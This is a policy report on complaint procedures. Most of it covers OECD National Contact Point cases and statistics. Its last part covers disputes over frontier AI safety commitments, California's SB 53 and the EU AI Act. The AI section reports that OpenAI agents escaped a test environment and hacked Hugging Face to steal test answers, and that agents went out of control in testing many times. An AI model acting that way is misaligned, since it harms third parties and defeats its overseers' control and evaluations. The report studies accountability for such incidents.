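| Follow-up due | May 2026 | December 2026 | September 2026 |

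The French contact point was the fastest but still took about twice the recommended time. The Telenor complaint took longest partly because mediation had to wait for the sale and then for the study. In the Netherlands, heavy caseloads and increasingly complex international complaints have often caused delays, according to a peer review summarised in the OECD's *Dutch NCP is trusted and effective* (2026). Four years is especially long for a complaint about software, because the company may have replaced the system before anyone rules on it.

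The Norwegian and French contact points handled confidential company information in opposite ways. Telenor said that sharing its risk assessments could endanger people in Myanmar. The Norwegian contact point accepted only information that it could also show the complainants, so it never saw Telenor's assessments of the sale. It acknowledged that these assessments might have changed some of its conclusions. The French contact point accepted Shein's audit documents in confidence and did not pass them to the members of parliament.

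The Norwegian approach is fairer to complainants, who can answer everything the contact point relies on, but the contact point may have to base its decision on press reports and the company's general assurances. The French approach gives the contact point more evidence, but complainants can't help it spot errors or omissions. That help could matter a great deal when the evidence is technical, since contact points have few specialists of their own. A contact point could perhaps let an independent expert examine the confidential material and report to both sides, much as one reviewed company records in the Heineken mediation.

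It is too early to say whether the findings have had much effect. The OECD's record of the Uber complaint lists no follow-up statement, and the Norwegian contact point's follow-up is not due until 11 December 2026. Planned follow-ups often do not happen on time. According to the OECD, contact points planned follow-ups for 16 of the complaints they concluded in 2024, but reported following up on recommendations in only six cases in 2025.

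## How often complaints succeed, and what the successes share

Contact points closed 152 complaints between 2023 and 2025, and 29 of them, about one in five, ended in an agreement. Complaints from communities and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) succeeded less often in the two years before that, with three agreements from 45 complaints. Payments to victims are even rarer than agreements.

### From 120 complaints to seven agreements

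Contact points received 120 complaints in 2025, more than double the previous record of 58 in 2020. Individuals filed about 85 of them (71%), up from about 13 in 2024. Other groups filed roughly as many as usual. The OECD thinks contact points' efforts to publicise themselves may partly explain the rise.

In the same year, contact points closed 56 complaints, many of them from earlier years. They rejected 26 and accepted 30. Twelve of the accepted complaints went to mediation, and three of those ended in an agreement, although the OECD counts seven agreements for the year.

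The two figures are compatible. Contact points made determinations in seven complaints, which the OECD says is 30% of those that ended without agreement. About 23 of the 30 accepted complaints therefore ended without agreement and seven ended with one, so four agreements must have been reached without mediation by a contact point. Parties sometimes settle through a court case, a company's own complaint channel or direct talks while the contact point is still handling the complaint. The OECD says contact points "facilitated" all seven agreements, which may overstate their role.

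The success rate for 2025 depends on the denominator:

- 25% of mediated complaints (3 of 12) ended in agreement.
- 23% of accepted complaints (7 of 30) did.
- 13% of closed complaints (7 of 56) did.
- Dividing by all 120 new complaints would give 6%, but this figure means little, because contact points had not finished with most of them.

For someone deciding whether to complain, the 13% is the most useful starting point because it includes the risk of rejection. That risk varies with the type of complainant. Among complaints closed in 2025, contact points had accepted 12 of 14 from NGOs and five of eight from trade unions, but only 11 of 28 from individuals. The OECD suggests that individuals find it hard to build a case and may misunderstand what contact points can do. If contact points accept complaints filed in 2025 at the same rates, they will reject about half of them.

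A complaint can also end in a determination. All seven in 2025 went against the company, including those about Uber, Telenor and Shein. Over three years, 15 of 17 determinations went entirely against the company, one was mixed and one was favourable. This is weak evidence of bias, since contact points mostly judge companies that have refused to take part or failed to reach agreement.

Recommendations are much more common. Contact points made them in 25 of the 30 complaints they concluded in 2025, including all but one of those that ended without agreement. It is harder to say whether companies act on them. Contact points followed up on recommendations in only six cases in 2025, though they had planned to do so in 16. In two of the six, the company had done everything the contact point recommended, and in another two it had done nothing. In the remaining two, the contact point reported what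 each side said and drew no conclusion, as the British contact point had done with Vedanta.

Some of the missing follow-ups may be late. But contact points planned another 20 for complaints concluded in 2025, so the backlog will probably grow.

### Why the mediation rate fell from 73% to 25%

The OECD's annual reports allow a comparison over three years. Some of the counts below come from converting its percentages back into numbers.

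| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints received | 56 | 56 | 120 |
| Complaints closed | 44 | 52 | 56 |
| Accepted, among those closed | 29 | 30 | 30 |
| Known mediations | 11 | 7 | 12 |
| Agreements after mediation | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| All agreements | 15 | 7 | 7 |
| No agreement because the company refused to engage | 9 | 13 | 9 |
| Determinations | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Average duration in days | 962 | 1,053 | 883 |

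The share of mediations that succeeded fell from 73% to 57% and then to 25%. There were so few mediations that each one moves the annual rate by eight to 14 percentage points. Half of the 30 mediations over the three years succeeded, which is a better guide than any single year's rate. The total number of agreements was the same in 2024 and 2025, even though the success rate of mediations fell by more than half.

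Companies' reluctance might explain part of the fall. Fewer companies refused to engage in 2025 than in 2024, and those newly persuaded to talk may have been the least willing to settle. But this does not explain the difference from 2023, when contact points mediated almost as many complaints and the same number of companies refused.

Nine companies refused in 2023 and nine in 2025. As a share of complaints that ended without agreement, refusals fell from 64% to 39%, because more complaints failed for other reasons. The OECD also treats this fall as a success.

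Settlements outside mediation account for much of the high total for 2023. According to the OECD's report for that year, *Increasing impact, addressing challenges*, almost half of the closed complaints had involved parallel proceedings, such as a court case or a complaint to another contact point. In a South Korean complaint about the fashion company Chanel, a union and the company settled some issues in mediation and others in parallel to it. The contact point's contribution to such a result is hard to separate from other influences.

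One office can also distort a year's figures. New Zealand received eight complaints in 2015 and did not formally close them until 2024. The OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct in a changing landscape* leaves them out of the average duration for 2024, which lowers it from 1,214 days to 1,053. Without them, that year's acceptance rate rises from 58% to 64%.

The same report gives a more doubtful figure, a failure rate of only 19% when the parties engaged "in good faith", although three of the seven known mediations that year failed. Both figures can be right only if some parties that attended mediation did not count as acting in good faith. A success rate that leaves out uncooperative companies is of little use to a complainant who cannot know in advance how the company will behave.

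The average length of a complaint also rose from 695 days in 2018 to more than 1,000 in 2024, then fell by about six months in 2025. Two complaints closed in 2025 had each lasted more than five and a half years.

### Agreements and remedy

An agreement may not repair any harm, since the OECD counts promises of further dialogue and better due diligence as well as compensation. In 2024, for example, an international union federation reached an agreement with the Swiss bank Lombard Odier, which had invested in a hotel operator accused of dismissing strikers and having them imprisoned. The bank affirmed workers' rights and agreed to help organize other investors to press the operator. The strikers got nothing directly from the agreement, though it may have been the most an investor could offer.

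OECD Watch's *Remedy Remains Rare* (2015) reviewed 15 years of complaints to see whether victims obtained remedy. According to SOMO's *OECD watchdog calls for reform of failing complaint system*, only three of the 250 complaints reviewed, or 1%, improved conditions for victims. Another 13% brought some benefit, such as a better company policy. Mines and Communities' *OECD watchdog calls for reform of failing complaint system* (2015) adds that 72 of the complaints went to the British contact point and 33 to the American one, together more than 40% of the total.

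OECD Watch's *The State of Remedy under the OECD Guidelines* (2018) uses the United Nations' definition of remedy, which includes apologies, restitution, compensation, punishment and guarantees that the harm will not happen again. It adds two results that demand less of a company: a determination that acknowledges wrongdoing, and a commitment to change policy. By this standard, five of the 18 NGO and community complaints concluded in 2017 produced some remedy, but only Heineken's former workers received compensation.

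The other four show how much the definition covers:

- **KPO**, an oil and gas consortium in Kazakhstan, received a partly critical finding from the British contact point about its effects on nearby households. The complainants felt that the process had not really dealt with the families' losses.
- **Andritz**, an Austrian company involved in a dam in Laos, agreed to strengthen its due diligence and disclosure after three years of mediation. The dam's design did not change.
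- **Socfin**, a Belgian plantation group, promised better policies but blocked a plan to repair harm at its Cameroonian subsidiary.
- **Arrow International**, a building company in New Zealand, published a social responsibility policy after complaints about slow repairs to earthquake-damaged homes. The contact point did not decide whether the complaints were justified.

These results have some value, especially to people whom the company might harm in future, but few victims whose houses were damaged would consider a new policy a remedy. The OECD and OECD Watch also count different complaints. The OECD includes those from unions and individuals, while OECD Watch concentrates on those from NGOs and communities. OECD Watch's total for 2017 therefore left out two union successes, including a change of policy at the football federation FIFA.

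OECD Watch's definition of success counts determinations as well as agreements. Applying it to all the complaints closed in 2025 doubles the number of successes from seven to 14, a quarter of the total. Counting only compensation would presumably leave very few.

### OECD Watch's yearly figures

OECD Watch has published a review of NGO and community complaints almost every year since. Its figures are low for most years, but they have improved somewhat:

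- **2018:** OECD Watch's *Report finds only two OECD Natl. Contact Point cases brought by NGOs* (2019) gives the year's main result in its title. It also says that 9% of all complaints reached agreement, but four of 34, the numbers it cites, is 12%.
- **2019:** One of 14 complaints reached agreement, and contact points rejected five without offering to help, according to OECD Watch's *The State of Remedy 2020*. Indigenous complainants withdrew another, partly because of strict confidentiality rules and fears for their safety.
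- **2021:** Two of 22 reached full agreement, and contact points rejected half, according to OECD Watch's *2021 State of Remedy* (2022). South Korea's alone rejected eight.
- **2022:** One of 23 reached agreement, though OECD Watch's *Examining outcomes of complaints concluded in 2022* also records fewer rejections and more determinations.
- **2023:** Contact points helped to produce three agreements, and the parties to another complaint reached one on their own (OECD Watch's *Analysing community and NGO-led complaints concluded in 2023*).
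- **2024:** The result was the same, with three agreements and one outside the procedure (OECD Watch's *Analysing community and NGO-led complaints concluded in 2024*).

The OECD counted 15 agreements in 2023, its best recent year, but OECD Watch found only four in complaints from NGOs and communities. If both worked from the same list, unions and individuals must have reached most of the others. A good year for the procedure as a whole may therefore do little for communities that have lost land or clean water.

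OECD Watch's latest review, *Annual analysis of community and NGO-led National Contact Point complaints* (2026), acknowledges that many complaints have contributed to remedy or changed business practice, but its main recommendation is to replace voluntary standards with binding regulation. OECD Watch is a campaigning network whose members bring complaints, so it has an interest in showing that the procedure needs reform, while the OECD has an interest in showing that the procedure works. Their figures conflict less than their headline claims, because the OECD emphasises mediations and OECD Watch emphasises what victims received.

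### Academic studies and the view from business

Academic work on contact points often examines a few complaints closely instead of counting them all. Carolei, for example, compared Norwegian, Swiss and British decisions on non-profits, and Krajewski and his co-authors studied the German contact point. This method can explain why similar complaints ended differently, as those about Gamma and Trovicor did, but it cannot produce a success rate. Marshall (2016), in *OECD National Contact Points*, asks how contact points can handle conflict better so that vulnerable communities obtain remedy.

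*Confronting challenges to substantive remedy for victims*, a legal article, distinguishes procedural remedy, which means that people can bring a complaint and have someone deal with it, from substantive remedy, which means that they receive reparation. Acceptance rates and durations measure procedural remedy, while payments or repairs measure substantive remedy. A contact point could greatly improve procedural remedy without any change in substantive remedy.

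The OECD's own reviews combine totals with selected examples. Dovey, Bijelic and Holm, three OECD officials, wrote one for the procedure's 15th anniversary. For the 20th-anniversary review, the OECD (2020) consulted business, unions, OECD Watch and outside experts, and summarised 20 notable complaints to show what each contributed to remedy. Such examples show that the procedure can work, but they are weak evidence of how often it does, since contact points had handled more than 500 complaints by then.

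The OECD's *The business case for engaging with the National Contact Points* argues that companies gain by taking part because they may avoid the cost of a longer dispute, protect their reputation, keep their access to government support and improve their due diligence. Many companies still decline, and a complaint about Suzuki's treatment of workers in Thailand shows why. The company refused mediation because Thai courts were already dealing with the dispute, and the Japanese contact point closed the complaint. Thailand's Supreme Court later ruled the workers' strike unlawful, and Suzuki seems to have lost nothing by refusing mediation.

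Organised business, however, does not oppose stronger contact points. Business at OECD's *Responsible Business Conduct Committee* page lists a March 2024 joint statement in which the business group, the trade unions' committee and OECD Watch asked governments to provide adequate resources and leadership. These groups represent both sides of most complaints and agree that the offices need more money, so governments have little excuse for leaving some offices with a tenth of a post.

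### Why some contact points do better

Funding is part of the explanation. The network's staff grew from 83 full-time equivalents in 2024 to 93 in 2025, but complaints more than doubled. Half of the contact points had staff join or leave in 2025, and new officials have to learn complaints that may have been filed before they started. Staffing also has little relation to workload. Germany received 9% of all complaints between 2023 and 2025 with one to two full-time posts, while France received 8% with more than three.

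Staffing does not explain everything, though. Switzerland also has only one to two posts, yet its contact point arranged the agreement with Lombard Odier and the earlier one with the palm oil roundtable. South Korea's contact point had more than three posts in 2025, but OECD Watch singled it out for rejecting complaints in 2021, when its staffing may have been different.

Independence seems to matter too, although the evidence comes from individual complaints. The Canadian contact point drafted a decision to accept a complaint about the finances and ownership of the company Sakto, then rejected it. By its own account, Sakto had involved a member of parliament, and its lawyers had written to the deputy justice minister. The contact point blamed the complainant for publishing the confidential draft. OECD Watch replied that the complainant published it only because the contact point had changed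 its mind. The Dutch contact point, whose independent members make the decisions, withstood similar pressure in the Heineken complaint.

Procedural rules can end a complaint before anyone discusses the harm. The Italian contact point proposed confidentiality terms so strict that Survival International could not have disclosed during mediation that it had filed a complaint about a dam in Ethiopia. Survival refused the terms, and the people affected got no remedy.

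OECD Watch has scored 51 contact points on practices like these. Its *Guiding role of NCP* finds that only two meet its standard for steering mediation towards agreements that address past harm. Its *NCP Evaluations* credits just 19 with a website that properly explains the OECD Guidelines and the contact point's work. OECD Watch chose the criteria and did the scoring itself, so the scores are best read as a list of weaknesses rather than a neutral ranking.

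Companies have a reason to negotiate if a contact point might issue a determination, but few contact points issue determinations and few governments attach further consequences to them. The 2023 revision allows contact points to tell other government agencies when a party does not engage in good faith. That option could matter more than extra mediators, because a third of the 89 complaints accepted and closed in the last three years failed when the company refused to engage.

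### Complaints drafted with AI

Complaints drafted with AI have become a new problem as complaints from individuals have risen, and they can require a lot of checking. In the Australian labour-hire complaint, the examiner saw signs of AI use. The complainant cited paragraphs that do not exist, and when the Australian National Contact Point queried them, he sent a corrected "clause mapping" that included two chapters he had not mentioned before. The examiner added a five-page annex on AI and contact point complaints to his final statement.

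The OECD gives no count of complaints drafted with AI, and a badly organised complaint may have been written entirely by a person, so it would be wrong to blame AI for the surge. AI could help the people who now do worst in the procedure by explaining the criteria or translating their evidence. The Bulgarian contact point added an AI assistant to its website in December 2025 to help visitors.

With AI, a complainant can now produce pages of plausible argument in minutes, while an official still has to check every reference. An office with one employee could lose weeks to this. It would be reasonable to ask complainants to confirm that they have checked their citations, but not to reject a complaint just because its author used AI, since the harm it describes may be real.

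### What the successful complaints have in common

The complaints described in earlier sections are not a random sample, so they cannot show how often the procedure works, but readers can compare the conditions in which it did. The last column gives the time from the complaint to the final statement or agreement.

| Company | Did it engage? | Finding | Payment or change | Outside pressure | Time |
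|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vedanta | Refused mediation | Against | None clearly due to the complaint | Indian authorities, investors, campaigners | 9 months |
| China Gold | No | Had "not demonstrated" observance | None known | Canadian trade penalty | 14 months |
| Eni | Yes | None | Promised drainage work | International human rights group | 19 months |
| Heineken | Yes | None | Payment and new policy | Press, possible loss of state support | 20 months |
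| Gamma | One meeting | Against | None known | Campaigners, criminal complaints | 22 months |
| ING | Yes | None | Climate targets, partly planned already | Campaigners | 23 months |
| Shein | One meeting | Against | Some new policies before the finding | Campaigners, regulators | 27 months |
| Bonsucro | Yes, but talks failed | Partly against | New code; its member paid later | Lawsuit against the member | 34 months |
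| Uber | No agreed terms for talks | Against | None known | Courts, data regulator | 49 months |
| Telenor | Yes, partial agreement | Against | Paid for a study | Press, threatened lawsuit | 52 months |
| ANZ | Yes, but early talks failed | Critical statement | Payment and new policies | Press, parliament, public inquiry | 44 months to statement, 64 to agreement |
| British Airways | Answered the complaint | None yet | None known | Campaigners | Pending in April 2026 |
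| Meta | Not public | None | None known | Lawsuits, campaigners | No public outcome after almost 5 years |

Heineken and ANZ both paid after negotiating with people they had harmed or helped to harm, and in both cases other organisations supported the complainants. Neither company paid because a contact point had ordered it to. Heineken settled without a finding, while ANZ resisted for 20 months after the critical statement. Findings against Vedanta and Gamma led to no known payment. A finding therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient for payment, although the prospect of one probably helped to keep Heineken negotiating.

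Outside pressure appears in every row, so it cannot by itself explain why some complaints succeed and others fail. Whether the pressure threatens something the company values matters more. ANZ faced pressure from members of parliament and a public inquiry into its industry at home, whereas China Gold risked losing trade officials' help, which it hardly needed. Telenor may now face stronger pressure because victims of repression in Myanmar are suing it in Norway, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Progress and pushback*.

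It also helps if the people in the talks can deliver what the complainants want. Eni could build drains and Heineken could pay its former workers, but Gamma sent a lawyer who had no authority to decide anything. In a complaint about land in Indonesia, the cement company Holcim discussed possible remedies for 826 households. The forestry ministry, which had received the land from Holcim, refused to join the talks, and they produced no result.

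How quickly a complaint ends is a poorer guide to its success. The complaint against Vedanta was the fastest and achieved little, while the one against ANZ led to payments for 1,096 families after taking longer than any other in the table that has ended. Annual statistics can miss such payments, because the Australian contact point had closed the ANZ complaint in 2018 without an agreement. The Bonsucro complaint also ended without an agreement in 2022, three years before Mitr Phol paid the villagers. A count of agreements at closure leaves out both payments but includes settlements that a court case may have produced with little help from a contact point.

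## Frontier AI commitments and the complaints made about them so far

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have made many public promises about safety since 2023. None of the main voluntary texts gives outsiders a way to complain that a company has broken its promises. People have complained anyway, through open letters, the press and appeals to state officials. Nobody has published a ruling on the two best-documented complaints, about Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. A third dispute, over OpenAI agents that hacked another company, reached a California court in November 2026.

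### What the companies promised

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu.ai from China. Others had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

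Each company promised to assess the risks of its models, including before deploying them, and to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. It would publish a framework explaining how it would keep risks below those thresholds, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not do so. The companies also promised internal accountability and public transparency about these measures, and agreed to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments take part in assessing the risks.

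These promises leave the companies a lot of discretion. Each company sets its own thresholds, and it may withhold information that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. A company could satisfy the last promise by explaining that no outsiders take part. The commitments do not specify who decides whether a company has kept them, and they include nothing for anyone harmed by a breach.

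There was already some reason to doubt voluntary commitments before the Seoul summit. At the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, four developers had agreed to open their systems to testing before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that three of them had yet to give the UK's AI safety institute the agreed access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. When Computer Weekly asked the British government whether voluntary commitments were enough, the government said the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

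The companies' own frameworks are more specific. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has two risk levels, "High" and "Critical", and attaches safeguards to each. But OpenAI can rewrite the framework. When it revised the text in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A contact point could compare ING's climate targets with the Paris Agreement, but a complaint about OpenAI's framework has to rely mostly on what OpenAI chose to put in it.

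The Hiroshima code of conduct, which the G7 issued in October 2023, has 11 recommended actions for developers of advanced AI. They include assessing risks, publishing what a model can and cannot safely do, and sharing information about incidents. The OECD runs the reporting framework for the code, now in version 2.0. Companies that choose to take part answer a common set of questions, and the OECD publishes their answers. This makes companies easier to compare, but the answers are self-reported. The code encourages developers to let outsiders report vulnerabilities, for instance by offering rewards, but this doesn't help someone who thinks a company has broken a promise. The reporting framework has no complaint procedure, so an outsider who thought a company's answers were false would have to bring a complaint under the OECD Guidelines, through the contact points that the OECD also supports.

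### Gemini 2.5 Pro: a safety report that came late

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to anyone for free on 25 March 2025. It published no information about safety testing that day. On 3 April its head of product for Gemini said there was no "model card" because the release was "experimental". A model card describes how a company built and tested a model. Google published a six-page card three weeks after the launch and a longer report in late June.

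*Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, records that Google also declined to tell Fortune in April whether the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model. The institute is the government body that examines frontier models.

On 29 August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the head of Google DeepMind, the company's London-based AI laboratory, now lists 63. The signatories relied on the Seoul commitments and asked Google for three things:

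- a definition of "deployment" that covers any model the public can use;
- a timetable for publishing safety reports on all future models;
- the names of the government bodies and other outsiders that test each model, and when they do so.

Google responded that it was keeping its public commitments, including the Seoul ones. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reports that Google said its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers". But Google told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 with U.K. AISI only after the model's release in March.

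Google's defence of the timing is weak, because a model that anyone can use carries the same risks whether or not the company calls it experimental. But whether Google broke the wording of the Seoul commitments is less clear than the parliamentarians suggest in their letter, because the commitments set no deadline for a safety report and do not require a government body to test a model before release. The parliamentarians had a better argument about Google's refusal to say who had tested the model, since Google had promised to explain this.

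An older promise would have suited the complaint better. At the White House in July 2023, Google agreed to publish reports for all major public releases of models more powerful than the existing best, as Fortune (2025) noted when it first reported the missing model card. Google advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", so it could hardly have argued that the promise did not apply. The parliamentarians may have preferred the Seoul text because their own government had helped to negotiate it.

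The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments but set up no body to interpret them, so nobody had the job of deciding who was right. The parliamentarians addressed their letter to Google, the company they were accusing, and Google denied the accusation. The public did learn that the institute had tested the model, although Google might have disclosed this without the letter.

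Other companies have also relied on definitions to avoid publishing reports. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 in 2025, on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model". Nolan notes that OpenAI's reasoning models did better than GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. OpenAI's claim is easier to check than Google's "experimental" label, but each company decided for itself what its promise covered.

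### GPT-5.3-Codex: a promise with a law behind it

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first it treated as High risk for cybersecurity. For such models, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards against misalignment, which here means a model deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI released the model without these safeguards. Nolan (2026) reported both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

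Unlike the British parliamentarians, the Midas Project had a law to rely on. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and make no misleading statements about whether they comply. Violations can carry penalties of up to $1 million, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. A company can change its framework, but it has to publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called this a low floor because a company only has to adopt a plan of its choice and be honest about it.

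OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. In its view, the framework required the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI admitted that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

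Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the text did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

OpenAI may be reading the framework as it was intended. But the company dealt with uncertainty inconsistently. In its safety report, OpenAI acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold for cybersecurity, but treated it as High anyway. It also had no definitive evidence about autonomy, but in that case it assumed the model fell below the threshold, so the additional safeguards were not required.

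Only the California Attorney General can seek a penalty. His office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. No decision on the allegation is public. The Midas Project could not demand a decision and cannot know whether anyone considered its arguments. The Philippine worker whose complaint failed in Australia was at least given reasons for the rejection, after eight months.

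### The attack on Hugging Face

The argument about autonomy came up again five months later, over a much more serious incident. In July 2026, agents running on two OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, broke out of a test environment. They hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. The attack lasted about two and a half days.

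Critics then asked whether OpenAI had reached its own highest threshold. A model counts as Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems by itself, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" at this level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

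Johnston thought "a plain reading" put the models over the Critical threshold, but conceded that the wording was open to dispute. The threshold refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and it is unclear whether the ones used against Hugging Face were severe enough. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models were Critical, and promised a technical report instead. It later paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to a letter from 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). The pause was close to what the critics said the framework required.

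Johnston also argued that a model able to work for days clearly had long-range autonomy, so OpenAI could no longer use its February excuse for leaving out the misalignment safeguards. The argument is convincing for the models in the attack, but it does not prove OpenAI was wrong about the older GPT-5.3-Codex.

This time governments took up the matter. Fifteen states demanded an explanation from OpenAI in August (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). California opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state sued on 16 November.

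The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges in part that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models in secure environments under constant monitoring, but failed to follow its own policies. Possible's complaint about British Airways also compared what a company told the public with what it did. Unlike a National Contact Point, a court can impose penalties and order OpenAI to change how it tests models.

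The title page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. But an unfair competition claim can rest on the breach of another law, so this does not show that the state thinks OpenAI complied with SB 53. According to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026), OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company took misalignment seriously and would continue to engage with the state.

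| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.3-Codex | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | Explain who tests a model and be open about the results | Add safeguards against misalignment at High cyber risk | Halt development at Critical risk; test models securely |
| Company's answer | It kept its commitments | The safeguards were not required | Every major laboratory has this problem |
| Who could decide | Nobody | California Attorney General | California court |
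| Result | Denial | No public decision | Pause by OpenAI; lawsuit pending |

### What SB 53 and EU law let people report

The law gives outsiders and employees a few ways to report a frontier AI developer, but most cover dangerous incidents or breaches of the law, not broken promises as such.

| Law | Who reports | To whom | About what |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers (compulsory) and members of the public | California's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents |
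| SB 53 | Employees who work on these risks | Attorney General, federal authorities or senior colleagues | Catastrophic dangers or breaches of SB 53 |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the riskiest models (compulsory) | EU AI Office | Serious incidents |
| EU AI Act | Businesses that build on a model | EU AI Office | Breaches by the model's developer |
| EU AI Act | Employees | EU AI Office or national authorities | Breaches of the Act |

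In California, the public can use the state's reporting route only for critical safety incidents, so nobody could use it to report a late model card. Loss of control over a model counts as such an incident only if it kills or injures someone. The attack on Hugging Face would therefore have to qualify in another way, for instance because a model had deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely.

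The person who reports an incident may also never learn what came of it. SB 53 exempts incident reports and employees' reports from the state's public records law, according to the California Legislature's digest of the bill. The exemption has a good reason, since a report might describe a weakness that others could exploit. But contact points publish final statements that leave out sensitive details, and SB 53 requires nothing similar for individual reports.

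Before the law took effect, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation raised a more basic objection in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). It said the state has no systematic way to check whether developers follow their frameworks, and so depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The disputes of 2026 support this objection. A watchdog raised the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, and California's investigation followed an attack that another company had discovered.

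Even a subpoena has had limited success so far. According to California's complaint, OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. The state says it received mostly public information and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. These are one side's allegations. If they are true, a judge can compel disclosure, which the British contact point could not do when Gamma refused to name its customers.

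Under the EU's AI Act, businesses that build products on a general-purpose model can file a complaint about its developer. Anyone else can complain to a national authority about a breach of the Act, but only the European Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models. A complaint about such a model from a user or campaign group would therefore lead to enforcement only if the Commission chose to act.

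California also negotiated a safety promise from OpenAI when the company wanted to restructure in 2025. OpenAI's concessions included giving priority to safety, according to *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025). California had more leverage than the governments at Seoul because OpenAI needed something from it. Canada used similar leverage when it made trade support depend on mining companies' cooperation with its contact point. But a state has this leverage only when a company needs its approval.

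### Outside reviews

Developers sometimes have outsiders examine their safety work. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and METR published a detailed report in late August 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

An evaluator like METR can supply technical expertise that most contact points lack. But OpenAI itself brought in METR, while in the Heineken mediation both sides approved the expert who examined the records.

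METR does not hear complaints either. Someone who believed OpenAI had broken a promise could not require METR to investigate, and OpenAI would not have to answer if METR did. METR depends on developers for access, so a company that expects a bad review may be able to avoid one by not cooperating. METR also cannot protect employees who talk to it, which became an issue at OpenAI in October.

### Three dismissals and the supply of evidence

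OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, became public at the start of October 2026. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported on 2 October that an internal investigation had found they mishandled sensitive information. A week later the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, and the company responded.

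OpenAI said it had dismissed them for a "breach of trust" after finding that they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no more detail, according to ABC News.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him it dismissed him for how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable and, according to the letter, took care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. He believes that OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety before its near-term interests. The researchers feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

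Constantin writes that OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

The public evidence does not show which account is right, and both could be partly right. Korbak could have had permission to talk to METR and still have broken a rule about how to do it. The disappearing messages give OpenAI a reason to worry about what it cannot check, but they also leave the researchers without a record that might clear them.

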